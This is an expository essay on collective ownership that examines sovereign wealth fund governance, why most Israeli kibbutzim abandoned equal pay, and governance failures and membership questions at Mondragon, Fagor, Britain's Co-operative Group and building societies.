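The main international standard for these funds is the Santiago Principles, 24 guidelines on governance, investment and disclosure that a group of funds agreed on in 2008. The International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF) says that its members follow them voluntarily and that local law takes precedence. If a country's law let the prime minister approve every investment, the principles could not override it.

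Signing the Santiago Principles has not guaranteed compliance. *Santiago Compliance Index 2013* (2013), an outside assessment, found mixed compliance among signatory funds, and Bernstein and colleagues called actual compliance "quite limited". *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Paradox* (2026) found that transparency still varies and that state ownership continues to create opportunities for corruption.

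These assessments don't show whether funds that follow the principles lose less money. Testing that would require scoring many funds at one date, including funds that never signed, and then tracking their losses for years. Even a clear difference could mislead, because well-run funds have less to hide and so more reason to sign. Malaysia's older state fund, Khazanah, joined the forum, but 1MDB did not.

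Nauru started a new trust fund in 2015. In IFSWF's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment*, the fund rates its own legal structure as sound, but such a rating proves little by itself. The fund has also published its founding documents, so auditors and journalists can check what it does against specific rules.

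## Why did most kibbutzim abandon equal sharing?

A kibbutz is an Israeli community whose members jointly own its farms, factories and other property. For most of the twentieth century, every kibbutz paid its members equally, whatever work they did. In 1998 kibbutzim began switching to pay based on what people could earn elsewhere. By the end of 2025, only about one in eight still shared income equally, even among its older members.

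Ordinary people had little say over the public funds that politicians raided or wasted. Kibbutz members, by contrast, voted on decisions themselves and lived next door to the people who carried them out. Equal pay still broke down, mainly because a debt crisis left many kibbutzim with less to share just before skilled members could earn much more in the cities. The kibbutzim survived, and many still own valuable businesses.

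### What members owned

Ten men and two women founded the first kibbutz, Degania, in 1910 on leased land beside the Sea of Galilee. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's kibbutzim adapt to war, privatization, and a changing future* (2026) describes the model that grew out of it. Members handed all their earnings to a common treasury, which gave everyone equal allowances for food, housing, education and health care. The kibbutz assigned the work, and a general assembly of members made the decisions. Members ate in a shared dining hall, and their children slept in separate children's houses.

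Members had full control of the kibbutz collectively but owned almost nothing individually. The by-laws barred the kibbutz from dividing its property among them, even if it closed. Members could leave at any time, but they took only a modest sum with them, even after decades of work.

Equal sharing was an ideal, but it also served as insurance. Malaria was common among the early settlers, and on some days half of them were too ill to work. Nobody knew who would fall ill next or who would turn out to be a good farmer, so everyone valued a promise of equal support. That promise became less valuable to people who later found they were healthy, skilled and in demand.

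### The incentive to do less

In a commune of 400 people that shares everything equally, each member keeps 1/400 of any extra output. Suppose an evening's work produces 100 shekels, and a member would want at least 30 shekels to give up the evening. The member's share is a quarter of a shekel, so the member stays home. If all 400 stay home, the commune loses 40,000 shekels, or 100 each, and each member gains a free evening worth 30. Everyone ends up 70 shekels worse off than if they had all worked.

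With N members, each member's share is 1/N. The commune in this example would have to shrink to three people before a member's share, 33 shekels, was worth giving up the evening.

The problem arises because the commune shares what people earn from their work. Alaska shares only its fund's income, so a resident who works an extra shift keeps the pay and still gets the dividend.

When members differ in ability, equal sharing also gives the most productive a reason to leave. Suppose the 400 members form four equal groups, who produce 5,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 11,000 shekels each a month, and everyone receives the average of 8,000. Members of the most productive group could earn 3,000 more outside, so they leave, and the average falls to 7,000. Members who produce 9,000 now give up 2,000 a month instead of 1,000. If they leave too, the average falls to 6,000, and even the members who produce 7,000,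 who used to gain from sharing, could earn more elsewhere. An outsider who can produce only 4,000, however, has a good reason to apply.

### Why equal sharing lasted so long

Kibbutzim kept equal pay for almost nine decades, although on this reasoning a kibbutz should fall apart within a few years. In *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), which draws on historical data and his family's experience as kibbutz members, the economist Ran Abramitzky credits the members' idealism, the circumstances of the time, and the way kibbutzim were designed.

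That design made it easy for members to watch each other work. Anyone could count the bags of oranges a colleague had filled. Colleagues were also neighbours who ate together every day, so word got around. A Degania veteran recalled that nobody said anything to one man who had shirked, but the mood around him at dinner was so bad that he left the next morning. The hardest workers could expect prestigious posts, such as secretary or farm manager, instead of extra money.

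Kibbutzim also chose carefully whom to admit. Applicants lived on the kibbutz for a trial period of a year or two before members voted on them. Until the 1970s most newcomers came in groups from youth movements or the army, so they were young and had similar prospects. From the mid-1980s a central organisation screened applicants and turned away those with especially little education or skill.

The Forward's *Why The Idea Of An Egalitarian Kibbutz Was Always A Myth* argues that kibbutzim were hardly a radical experiment in equality, because they excluded unskilled Israelis and Jews who were not of European descent. This exclusion also matters economically because equal pay is much easier to sustain among people who would have earned similar amounts anyway.

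Shared belief also helped sustain equal sharing, and kibbutz schools taught children to value cooperation over competition. But each generation was less committed than the one before, partly because later generations, unlike the founders, were born into the kibbutz rather than choosing to join it.

Members who lost faith in the ideal still found it hard to leave. They had no savings, and their parents owned nothing to help them buy a flat in the city. For many years kibbutzim discouraged members from even getting a high school diploma. By the 1970s they allowed university courses in fields the kibbutz needed, such as agronomy, but not in law, which a member could practise anywhere.

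These defences seem to have worked fairly well against idleness. In all four Israeli censuses between 1961 and 1995, kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Jewish Israelis, whether urban or rural. How hard they worked during those hours is less clear. In a 2005 survey, people in kibbutzim with more equal pay rated their community's work ethic lower, even when researchers compared kibbutzim of similar wealth, though they rated their social life higher. The survey is weaker evidence than the censuses because it measured opinions and each kibbutz had chosen for itself whether to reform. But it fits the idea that neighbours can more easily see whether you turn up than how carefully you work.

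### Who left and who applied

Abramitzky (2008), in *The Limits of Equality*, found that the most productive kibbutz members were the most likely to leave. Of 1,577 working-age people in census records who lived on a kibbutz in 1983, 343 (22 percent) had left by 1995. Those with more education or higher-skilled jobs left more often.

Equal pay seems to have been part of the reason skilled members left kibbutzim. Skilled people move from the countryside to cities everywhere, but the difference in how often skilled and unskilled people left was larger in kibbutzim than in other rural areas. Overall, kibbutz members were less likely to leave than other rural Israelis, as you would expect if they had more to lose by leaving.

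The people who joined tended to be low earners. Over the same 12 years, only 90 of 16,789 outsiders in the census sample moved to a kibbutz, and before joining they had earned about 20 percent less than those who stayed out. This is a small sample, but the earnings gap may well have been larger among all applicants, since the kibbutzim had rejected the weakest candidates. People with little education were no more likely than others to join, probably because kibbutzim turned them away. A kibbutz could check a diploma more easily than it could judge how good someone was at their job.

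The other main finding in *The Limits of Equality* is that wealth held kibbutzim together. Members who leave give up their share of the common property, so they lose more by leaving a richer kibbutz. Suppose a member could earn 11,000 shekels a month in the city and receives 8,000 as an equal share of members' pooled earnings. If the kibbutz's factories and amenities are worth another 4,000 a month to each member, staying is worth 12,000. If bad investments cut that 4,000 to 1,000, staying is worth 9,000 and the member would do better in the city.

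A rich kibbutz could therefore sustain more equality than a poor one. A financial crisis in the late 1980s damaged some kibbutzim much more than others, which let Abramitzky test this idea. Kibbutzim left with fewer assets per member and worse credit ratings were the most likely to give up equal pay. The test is imperfect because a kibbutz that borrowed recklessly may have been badly run in other ways that also made members want to leave.

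### From debt to differential pay

In the early 1980s many kibbutzim borrowed heavily to expand their factories and enlarge members' homes so that their children could sleep there. High inflation made borrowing cheap because lenders often did not adjust loans for rising prices. If prices double, repaying a loan of 1 million shekels costs half as much in real terms.

In 1985 the Israeli government stopped the inflation with a programme that raised interest rates sharply. This left many kibbutzim with debts they could not repay. They eventually had some of these debts written off and got more time to pay others, but living standards fell and many members left. In the mid-1990s a high-tech boom raised the salaries skilled members could earn in the cities.

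Kibbutzim began to reform their pay in 1998. Abramitzky and Lavy (2014), in *How Responsive Is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistributive Policies*, describe how the new system worked:

1. Members who had jobs outside the kibbutz, about a quarter of the total, kept most of their salaries.
2. Members who worked inside it received wages based on what similar workers earned elsewhere.
3. The kibbutz taxed these incomes and used the money to guarantee a minimum income to older members and very low earners.

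Under equal sharing, the tax rate on extra earnings was effectively 100 percent. It then fell to between 20 and 50 percent. A member of a 400-person kibbutz who produced another 100 shekels had kept a quarter of a shekel before the change and kept at least 50 shekels after it.

Abramitzky and Lavy's *Supplement* (2014) shows what happened to pay in one kibbutz, where every member had previously received 8,661 shekels a month.

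| Education | Members | Average monthly pay after reform (shekels) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High school or less | 44 | 7,980 | −681 |
| College or similar | 36 | 8,592 | −69 |
| Master's degree | 20 | 10,060 | +1,399 |
| PhD | 2 | 10,881 | +2,220 |

The average for all 102 members was still 8,661 shekels, so in this kibbutz the change in pay moved money between members without adding any. Half of the least educated members received 6,929 shekels or less, a cut of at least 20 percent, which is a larger loss than their group's average suggests.

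Some kibbutzim changed more gradually. *Collective and Hybrid Kibbutzim* (Getz and Goldemberg, 2026) counts 80 that at some point used a mixed system, in which part of each member's income was an equal share and part depended on their earnings. Kibbutzim that have given up equal sharing call themselves "renewed". Besides introducing differential pay, they typically give members title to their homes and personal shares in the kibbutz's assets or in the income from those assets.

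### Did students respond to the reforms?

Under equal sharing, students could not expect to earn more in the kibbutz by doing well at school. After the reform, each extra year of education raised pay by about 8 percent in two kibbutzim that supplied data, the same as in the rest of Israel. Abramitzky and Lavy tested whether teenagers studied harder once education raised their pay prospects.

They compared 74 kibbutzim that reformed early, between 1998 and 2000, with 33 that reformed in 2003 or 2004. For each group they looked at students who started tenth grade in 1995 or 1996, before any reform, and in 1999 or 2000, when only the early group was reforming. If scores had risen by 5 points in the early group and by 2 points in the late group, they would have credited the reform with the 3-point difference. This method removes any improvement shared by all kibbutzim.

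The table shows the estimated effects. Some kibbutzim adopted market-based pay in full, while others kept higher taxes and a wider safety net.

| Outcome | Early group before reform | Effect of any reform | Three years of full reform | Three years of partial reform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished high school | 95.1% | +3.3 points | +2.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Average exam score | 70.6 | +3.5 | +4.3 | +1.2 |
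| Earned the national diploma | 54.9% | +4.9 points | +8.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Diploma qualified them for university | 51.6% | +6.0 points | +10.0 points | +2.5 points |

The overall rise in exam scores is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is borderline for finishing high school and for university-level diplomas, and weaker for diplomas in general. The effects of partial reform were too small to distinguish from zero. Students whose mothers had less education seemed to improve the most.

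The comparison between early and late reformers is convincing because students in the two groups had similar backgrounds and grades, and their results had been improving at the same rate. When Abramitzky and Lavy repeated the analysis using two sets of students from before the reforms, they found almost no effect. Better teaching is also an unlikely explanation, because most kibbutz teenagers attended high schools outside the kibbutz with students from other places. However, some students may have worked harder because a parent's income had fallen, or because the community had become less supportive in other ways.

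The benefits were less clear in the long run. By their late twenties or early thirties, students from the early group were about 7 percentage points more likely to have enrolled in an academic college, but slightly less likely to have gone to a university. In the basic comparison, the reform added about 0.05 years of education after high school, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Equal sharing had also harmed education much less than the theory might suggest. About 95 percent of students were already finishing high school, and kibbutz members averaged more years of schooling than comparable Israelis outside the kibbutzim.

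### The kibbutzim that stayed equal

According to Getz and Goldemberg, 33 kibbutzim had not fully switched to the renewed system by the end of 2025, down from 39 five years earlier. Twenty-six were collective and seven were hybrids. A hybrid kibbutz lets its existing members keep sharing equally but puts everyone who joins on the renewed system, so its collective part will shrink as those members die. Four of the 33 had already decided to become renewed, and another eight were discussing changes to their way of life.

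Even the 33 remaining collectives have loosened the old rules. Twenty-one charge for meals in the dining hall, and 25 let members buy a private car. All but two still run a dining hall, and those two, both kibbutzim of educators, were founded without one. Many renewed kibbutzim have closed theirs.

Wealth helps explain which kibbutzim kept equal sharing. Abramitzky and Lavy note that the kibbutzim that never reformed had suffered less in the debt crisis and lost fewer members beforehand. These kibbutzim then formed their own movement to revive egalitarian values, and often became more successful. Size seems to have mattered less. Abramitzky found that smaller kibbutzim were no more likely to keep equal pay, even though neighbours can put more pressure on each other in a small community. The remaining collective and hybrid kibbutzim have between 93 and 1,100 members.

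Religion may also have slowed the move away from equal sharing, but it has not prevented it. Regular prayers and religious rules are a burden to anyone who does not share the faith, so they may discourage people who only want the financial support. Religion also gives skilled members a non-financial reason to stay. Three religious kibbutzim still share equally, or 20 percent of the religious movement, compared with 11 and 12 percent in the two large secular movements. But these percentages imply only about 15 religious kibbutzim in total, so if two more of them reformed, the religious movement would have the lowest rate of the three. There were six religious collectives at the start of 2020, and one of the remaining three is now discussing reform.

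The pattern is similar for socialist belief. Of the two large secular movements, the Artzi had a stronger socialist tradition than the Takam. In the early 2000s, Artzi kibbutzim were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal sharing. By 2025 the gap had disappeared, with 11 percent of former Artzi kibbutzim and 12 percent of former Takam kibbutzim still collective or hybrid.

### What caused the change?

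Incentives alone cannot explain why the change came when it did. Free-riding and selective exit were possible from 1910 onwards, and most of the defences against them were still in place in 1980. Skilled members then came to give up more by staying, because the crisis reduced what a kibbutz could offer them while the high-tech boom improved their prospects in the city. Private insurance also became easier to buy, so members needed the kibbutz less for protection against bad luck.

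Debt better explains when kibbutzim reformed and why poorer ones were more likely to do so. But debt does not by itself require unequal pay. The founders were poor too, and they shared what little they had. Members in the 1990s, however, could easily move to a city where their skills were worth much more. The 1985 crisis also cannot easily explain why kibbutzim are still giving up equal sharing 40 years later, after many of them have grown rich.

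Fading belief in equality could help explain these later changes, but its effect is hard to measure separately because a tempting job offer may itself cause someone to lose that belief. The Artzi kibbutzim suggest that conviction matters, but mainly by delaying reform.

The loss of state support is the most disputed explanation. Some historians think the kibbutzim would have stayed few and poor without help from the Zionist movement and later the Israeli state, which relied on them to settle land and absorb immigrants. But subsidies had already become less important in the 1960s, and kibbutzim had perhaps their most prosperous decade after a right-wing government took office in 1977 and cut subsidies further. That prosperity partly depended on cheap loans, which worked much like a subsidy until 1985, so the effects of losing state support are hard to separate from those of the debt crisis.

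These causes probably worked together. Good outside jobs made equal pay harder to maintain, the debt crisis removed much of the wealth that had kept people from leaving, and members' beliefs determined how long each kibbutz resisted the change. All of this happened in one small country within about 15 years, so nobody can say precisely how much each cause contributed.

### Failure or adaptation?

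The founders would probably have called the reforms a failure, since most kibbutzim gave up equal sharing, the rule that made them distinctive. But the kibbutz is still a legal body that owns property for its members, and there is reasonable evidence that the members control it. They debated the new pay rules fiercely, and each kibbutz decided for itself whether and when to adopt them.

Common ownership of businesses has also lasted longer than equal pay. Padova (2026), in *Share of Kibbutzim With Equity Above 100 Million Shekels Has Nearly Doubled*, reports that 39 percent of kibbutzim had net assets of more than 100 million shekels in 2024, up from 20 percent in 2009. Inflation accounts for part of the increase. In a kibbutz of 400 members, 100 million shekels is 250,000 per member. About 64 percent of kibbutzim also run a separate renewable energy business. In a 2026 survey by the Institute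 for the Research of the Kibbutz at the University of Haifa, 52 percent of respondents described their kibbutz's finances as good and 16 percent as not good.

People also want to live on kibbutzim again. The kibbutz population fell from about 125,000 in 1990 to 115,000 in 2000, but it has nearly doubled since 2005, and most kibbutzim have long waiting lists. The number of owners has not necessarily grown as much. Getz and Goldemberg (2017) explain in *Survey of Demographic Growth in the Kibbutz 2017* that many kibbutzim have grown by adding neighbourhoods where people build their own houses and share local services, but mostly do not become members.

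The reforms were hardest on members who had relied on the kibbutz to support them in old age. A member who had worked in the laundry for 40 years had no savings or private property, and the guaranteed minimum replaced only part of the promised support. Younger members with marketable skills got higher pay and, in many cases, a home of their own.

Personal shares may also make members more willing to sell the common businesses. Under the old by-laws, no member could keep any of the proceeds from selling a factory, so members had little reason to consider an offer for it. If 400 members would split the price equally, an offer of 200 million shekels would give each of them 500,000 shekels, and a majority might accept it.

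## Who ends up controlling a large cooperative?

Members of a kibbutz usually know the people who run their factory. In a large cooperative, thousands or millions of owners have one vote each and most seldom use it, so a smaller group of insiders tends to take control. At Fagor, a Spanish appliance maker that collapsed in 2013, the insiders included the members in its home factories, though members made up only about three in ten of its workers. At Britain's Co-operative Group, which lost £2.5 billion the same year, they were a few hundred activists. Even so, worker-run firms don't seem to fail more often than other firms. The worst trouble comes when the owners want different things or cannot judge what their managers propose.

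### How Mondragon shares ownership

Fagor belonged to Mondragon, a federation of worker cooperatives that began in Spain's Basque Country in 1956. Mondragon's *Annual Report 2025* gives sales of €11.3 billion and an average workforce of 71,415. Each cooperative belongs to its own members, who can vote to leave the federation.

Every member has one vote in their cooperative's general assembly, whatever their job or investment, as Basterretxea, Cornforth and Heras-Saizarbitoria explain in *Corporate governance as a key aspect in the failure of worker cooperatives* (2020). The assembly elects a governing council, which appoints the managers. A separate elected body, the social council, takes workers' grievances to management.

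Members also have money at stake. They pay in a sum when they join, and the cooperative credits part of each year's profit to an account in their name. They earn interest on the account but generally cannot take out the capital until they retire or leave. If a member pays in €15,000 and the cooperative credits €2,000 a year for 20 years, the member leaves with €55,000. Another part of the profit goes into collective reserves, which no member can withdraw.

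Pay is more equal than in most companies, but less equal than it used to be. *Internationalization of the Social and Solidarity Economy* (Majetić, Errasti and Heiss, 2025) reports that the top salary was once three times the lowest and is now six times or more in some cooperatives.

The cooperatives also insure one another. Each pays at least 13 percent of its profit into a fund that evens out results within its division and covers part of the losses of struggling cooperatives. Members who lose their jobs can move to another cooperative. Mondragon's welfare mutual, LagunAro, also had €177.6 million set aside for employment support at the end of 2025.

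### How Fagor's members voted

Five former students of a technical college founded Fagor Electrodomésticos in 1956. By 2006 it had 10,543 workers and 18 factories in six countries. It had borrowed heavily to expand, above all to buy the French manufacturer Brandt in 2005. Spain's property boom then ended, appliance sales collapsed, and in 2013 the cooperative filed for bankruptcy with €1.1 billion of debt, according to Co-op News' *New trouble for Mondragon as two industrial co-ops leave the fold*. Several other Mondragon cooperatives share the Fagor name and still trade.

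Fagor had been in trouble for years before the slump, which hurt its competitors too. Its share of the Spanish market fell from 24.7 percent in 2000 to 18.4 percent in 2007. It launched a fridge in 2003, and over three years customers returned 30 percent of the units sold. The fridge business lost €14.5 million in 2004 alone. Even in 2012, Fagor made only 32 percent of its products in low-wage regions, compared with 50 percent at Bosch and 62 percent at Electrolux.

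Closing the fridge plant would have eliminated 600 to 700 jobs, most of them held by members. Managers never proposed it because they were sure the assembly would vote it down. A former social council member admitted to Basterretxea and colleagues that the council knew about the losses but used the threat of an assembly vote to protect the jobs.

Members were most interested in votes on their own pay. In 2006 they rejected a plan to cut the Christmas bonus by a quarter, and the chief executive left soon afterward. In May 2008 only 24.7 percent of members voted in the assembly. When they voted again on cutting the bonus that November, turnout reached 88.7 percent, and the cut passed by 1,262 votes to 1,149.

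Fagor's members mostly deferred to management on strategy. The assembly approved the purchase of Brandt with 82 percent in favour. One member of the governing council said they had no means of judging the deal and trusted the chief executive. A manager estimated that, until 2010, only four or five of the council's 12 members knew enough to question the executives. The council could dismiss managers whose plans failed, but only after Fagor had spent the money.

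Insider control therefore took two forms at Fagor. Managers largely decided what to buy, and members in the Basque factories decided what had to stay open. Most of the sales staff had no vote, and neither did any of the workers at the foreign companies Fagor had taken over. One manager recalled that when marketing staff designed a product range around what customers wanted, they were told that "the San Andrés plant needs to be fed".

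Basterretxea and colleagues rely mainly on 30 interviews conducted two to five years after the collapse. Half of the interviewees were senior executives, who had an obvious reason to blame the voters. But some social council members accepted part of the blame, and the turnout figures come from Fagor's own reports.

Fagor had survived crises in the 1970s and 1980s with the same voting rules. It was smaller then, and a division of Mondragon's bank could step in from outside to replace the managers of failing cooperatives. That division disappeared in 1991. The Bank of Spain also made the bank lend less to Mondragon's own cooperatives, which weakened the bank's supervision of them but also kept Fagor's collapse from bringing it down.

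Arando and Arenaza Bengoa (2020) write in *Inter-cooperation Mechanisms in Mondragon* that Fagor's closure cast doubt on the whole cooperative model. But the insurance worked fairly well for members. GEO's *Major Mondragon Co-operative Faltering* quotes Mondragon's promise to reassign Fagor's worker-members, retrain them or offer them early retirement, and many did move to other cooperatives. The promise did not mention workers who were not members.

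### When successful cooperatives leave

In December 2022 the lift manufacturer Orona and the industrial group Ulma left Mondragon. Naiz's *Ulma y Orona abandonan la Corporación Mondragon* (2022) reports that 72 percent of members at Orona and 80 percent at Ulma voted to leave. The two companies had accounted for 15 percent of the federation's sales and 13 percent of its workforce.

Both were profitable, so they had been paying more into the insurance than they took out. Co-op News reports that each contributed 10 percent of its profit to a common fund for struggling members. For Ulma, which made €75 million, that was €7.5 million a year, or about €1,400 per worker. Their departure resembles that of skilled members from kibbutzim with equal pay, except that whole businesses were leaving.

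But their stated complaint was about control. They accused the federation of "pressure" and "interference". The federation had also rejected their proposal for a looser relationship. They planned to keep some of the insurance, including LagunAro cover and job transfers for redundant workers. Two smaller cooperatives, Irizar and Ampo, had left in 2008.

The votes show that members could overrule the federation's leaders, which is good evidence that they had real control. Mondragon has since recovered some of what it lost. In 2025 it added 1,346 jobs and made a profit of €619 million, almost half of it at the bank.

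### Why members might stop admitting members

Orona had about 1,700 members and roughly 5,600 workers. Even if every member voted, those who chose to leave Mondragon made up fewer than a quarter of its workers. This fits a long-standing theory that successful cooperatives will hire employees instead of admitting members, until the members are a privileged minority. Economists call this process degeneration.

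Suppose a cooperative's 100 members share a profit of $2 million equally, or $20,000 each. Hiring 20 more people would add $200,000 to the profit after paying their wages. If the newcomers become members, 120 people share $2.2 million and each gets $18,333. If they remain employees, the original 100 get $22,000 each. The members therefore gain from hiring only if they don't admit the newcomers as members. If they then replace each retiring member with an employee, the remaining members' shares keep growing as the number of people who can vote falls.

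Mondragon partly fits the theory. In 2025, 9,708 of its 26,975 industrial workers worked at factories outside Spain, and none of the foreign workers are members, according to Majetić and colleagues. At Eroski, its supermarket group, 8,336 of about 28,200 workers are members. At least 41 percent of Mondragon's workforce therefore has no vote. The true share is probably higher, because this count leaves out non-members at its other Spanish businesses.

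| Cooperative | Workers | Members | Members as a share of workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consum, 2025 | 23,031 | about 21,600 | 94% |
| Eroski, 2025 | 28,200 | 8,336 | 30% |
| Orona, 2022 | about 5,600 | 1,700 | 30% |
| Fagor, 2006–07 | 10,543 | 3,082 | 29% |

Consum, a Spanish supermarket cooperative outside Mondragon, is the best counterexample to the idea that success and growth make degeneration inevitable. It created 1,162 jobs in 2025, according to Diari València's *Consum Closes 2025 with 9.7% Revenue Increase and 122 Million Profit*. It is close to Eroski in size and in the same industry, but nearly all of its workers are members.

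Cooperatives also exclude people for reasons other than self-interest. Majetić and colleagues report that some countries have no suitable law for cooperatives, and that many workers abroad have no experience of them. It would also be hard to offer a redundant worker in Mexico a job in the Basque Country. But the same research also lists Basque members' wish to protect their investments as a reason, which is what the theory predicts. Cooperatives that expanded abroad added more members at home than those that stayed local, so the original members did not exclude everyone.

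Mondragon's multinationals have drifted away from cooperative principles and made efforts to reverse this (Errasti, Bretos and colleagues, 2018). In 2003 and 2020, Mondragon's congress resolved to extend cooperative values to its subsidiaries. Many subsidiaries have adopted their parent companies' technology and management methods, but not membership or significant profit-sharing. Mondragon has also been interested in making Eroski's other workers members, but Co-op News reported that it had put this off because of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

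A legal limit can make degeneration less likely. In Uruguay, a worker cooperative keeps certain tax advantages only if it has no more than one permanent employee for every five members. Earlier research found no sign of degeneration there, but that may be due more to the rule than to the members' generosity.

### Why a departing member votes against investment

The horizon problem is worse the sooner a member expects to leave. Someone who puts $1,000 in a bank at 5 percent interest can withdraw $129.50 a year for ten years, after which nothing is left. Suppose a cooperative wants to keep $1,000 of a member's profit to buy a machine, and the member will leave in ten years without getting any of the capital back. To match the bank, the machine has to earn that member at least $129.50 a year, or about 13 percent of the $1,000.

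In general, if the interest rate is *i* and the member will leave in *T* years, the return they need is

*i* / (1 − (1 + *i*)^−*T*)

A permanent owner who could earn only 5 percent elsewhere would do well to buy a machine that returns 8 percent a year, but this member would vote against it.

A capital account reduces the problem by returning the money when the member leaves. If the account returns the full $1,000, the member needs only a 5 percent return, the same as the bank would have paid. The table assumes the investment earns the same return every year.

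| Years until the member leaves | No capital returned | Half returned | All returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 53.8% | 29.4% | 5% |
| 5 | 23.1% | 14.0% | 5% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 9.0% | 5% |
| 20 | 8.0% | 6.5% | 5% |
| 30 | 6.5% | 5.8% | 5% |

Mondragon's members are somewhere in the middle, because part of the profit goes into their accounts and part into the collective reserves. The accounts pay out what the cooperative credited to a member, not any increase in the value of the business, so members still have little reason to support a project that will pay off long after they retire. The accounts also tie workers' savings to the firm that employs them, so workers can lose both their savings and their jobs if it goes bankrupt.

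It is unclear how much the horizon problem matters in practice. Fagor's members approved enormous investments, and the cooperative failed partly because it had put so much borrowed money into Brandt and its own Basque factories.

### The Co-operative Group

Britain's Co-operative Group belongs to its customers. It runs food shops and funeral homes, and until 2013 it owned all of the Co-operative Bank. The bank almost collapsed after it bought the Britannia building society, a purchase that Channel 4 News' *Losses of £2.5bn cap disastrous year for Co-op* calls ill-advised, and failed in an attempt to buy 600 branches from Lloyds. It was £1.5 billion short of capital. Bondholders and hedge funds rescued it, and the group's stake fell to 30 percent, according to the Press and Journal's *Co-op reveals £2.5bn loss in worst year*. Mortgage Solutions' *Co-op posts £2.5bn loss after disastrous year*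 (2014) reports that £2.1 billion of the group's £2.5 billion loss for 2013 came from the bank.

The group asked Paul Myners, a former City minister, to review how it was run. *Report of the Independent Governance Review* (Myners, 2014) found only a "façade of control" by members. Regional boards chose 15 "lay" directors for the main board from about 35 eligible people. A person who reached a regional board therefore had a good chance of a seat overseeing a £13 billion business, whatever their experience. Five other directors came from independent cooperative societies, and the last was Myners. He told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that none of the lay directors had any serious business experience.

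Ordinary members had very little say. About 600 elected representatives, fewer than one in 10,000 members, would decide whether to accept Myners's reforms. He wrote that many of them had a "culture of entitlement" and resisted change to protect their own positions. Myners was not a neutral observer, because he resigned as a director after four months during an argument over the accounts. But an earlier inquiry by Christopher Kelly had also concluded that choosing directors from such a small pool made a serious failure almost inevitable.

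Inexperience was probably not the whole explanation, since professional boards at other British banks approved disastrous deals before the 2008 financial crisis. But the Co-operative Group's directors were in an especially weak position to challenge their executives.

Myners proposed a board made up entirely of professional directors and executives, a separate council to represent members, and a direct vote for every member. The reforms passed in August 2014 with 83 percent of the vote (Co-operative Group, 2014). The Grocer (2014) describes an 11-person board with an independent chair, five other independent directors and two executives. Members would nominate the other three, a concession Myners had not wanted.

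More than 90,000 members voted at the first annual meeting under the new rules, according to Mondaq's *One member one vote system used by members at Co-op Group AGM*. That was about 150 times the old electorate, but Myners's figures imply that the group had at least six million members, so no more than 1.5 percent took part. The Co-operative Group's *Co-op member-owners make their voices heard as part of today’s AGM* (2026) reports that members still voted on 11 motions in May 2026, some from the members' council. But professionals now hold eight of the 11 board seats. The reforms replaced control by activists with something closer to control by experts, who are better able to question managers but have weaker ties to the members.

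Turnout is low at other customer-owned firms too. At the Coventry Building Society, 4.93 percent of eligible members voted in 2026, and 99 percent of those voters approved the accounts, according to the society's *AGM results* (2026).

### Why building society members sold

Building societies are British savings and mortgage lenders that belong to their customers. Between 1989 and 2000, members of many of the largest voted to turn them into investor-owned companies, a change called demutualisation. Members usually received free shares or cash in return.

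Suppose a society has a million members and £1 billion in reserves, and each member saves £50 a year because it offers better rates than a bank. For a member who expects to stay ten years, those savings are worth about £386 today, at 5 percent interest. If the society converts and shares out the reserves, the same member gets £1,000. The member is better off converting, even though earlier members built up most of the reserves and later ones will lose the good rates. This is the horizon problem again, except that members are voting to spend old investments instead of refusing new ones. Some people, whom the press called carpetbaggers, opened accounts just to qualify for a payment.

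None of the building societies that converted into companies is still independent. Abbey National and Alliance & Leicester became part of the Spanish bank Santander, Barclays bought Woolwich, and Halifax is now part of Lloyds. The government nationalised Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley in 2008. Northern Rock had borrowed heavily from financial markets, whereas a building society must by law raise at least half of its funds from members. That suggests conversion made its failure more likely. But several ordinary banks also failed that year, and Britannia, which never converted, helped to bring down the Co-operative Bank.

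The simplest way to prevent such sales is to ensure that members gain nothing from them. An asset lock is a legal rule that sends any surplus to another organisation with a similar purpose when a mutual closes or converts. With a lock, the member in the example would give up £386 and get nothing. Nationwide, now the largest building society, did something similar from 1997 by making new members agree to give any conversion payment to charity. A lock has to be harder to repeal than an ordinary rule, or a majority that wants the money can vote to remove it first.

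The Co-operative Group tried to protect itself through its voting structure instead. Myners found that the structure's complicated tiers, which dated from a merger in 2000, were partly a defence against outsiders who might try to break up the group. The tiers worked, but they also protected the incumbents. The Co-operative Group (2014) said that its new rules would give full protection against demutualisation while letting members vote directly, so a cooperative can protect itself from being broken up without giving up direct voting.

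### Do cooperatives fail more often?

Fagor and the Co-operative Group are famous because they failed, so they are weak evidence about cooperatives in general. *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (Burdín, 2013) followed 29,125 Uruguayan firms that opened between 1997 and 2009, including 223 run by their workers. By the end of the study, 40 percent of the worker-run firms and 53 percent of the others had closed.

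The two groups differed in size and tax treatment, so Burdín also ran a comparison limited to firms that started with at least six workers, adjusting for size, wages, industry, start date and taxes. At any given age, a worker-run firm was 29 percent less likely to close than a similar conventional firm. If 10 percent of conventional firms of a certain age closed in a year, about 7 percent of similar worker-run firms would. The result held when Burdín excluded worker-run firms that had come to rely heavily on non-member employees.

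The survival advantage came from services, where firms need little machinery. There was no clear difference in manufacturing or transport. The study also can't rule out that cooperatives lasted longer because unusually committed people start them. Still, the finding counts against the idea that the horizon problem is fatal, because fewer than a tenth of Uruguay's worker-run firms gave members individual shares. Burdín suggests that worker-run firms lasted longer because they kept employment steadier.

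If cooperatives survive at least as well as other firms, a higher failure rate can't explain why they are rare. *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation* (Olsen, 2013) argues that few people start them, partly because workers lack savings and find it hard to borrow.

Hansmann explains the rarity differently. He thinks collective ownership works best when the owners want the same thing. Investors mostly want profit. Workers can disagree about pay, effort, job security and which plant to close, and settling those disputes takes time and money. Partners in a law firm do similar work, so they have less to argue about. At Fagor, the fridge workers wanted to keep a plant that was draining money from everyone else. The Co-operative Group had activists who cared about its social mission and millions of shoppers who mostly wanted cheap food. Investors sometimes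 disagree too, since some want quick returns and others can wait, but they can sell their shares.

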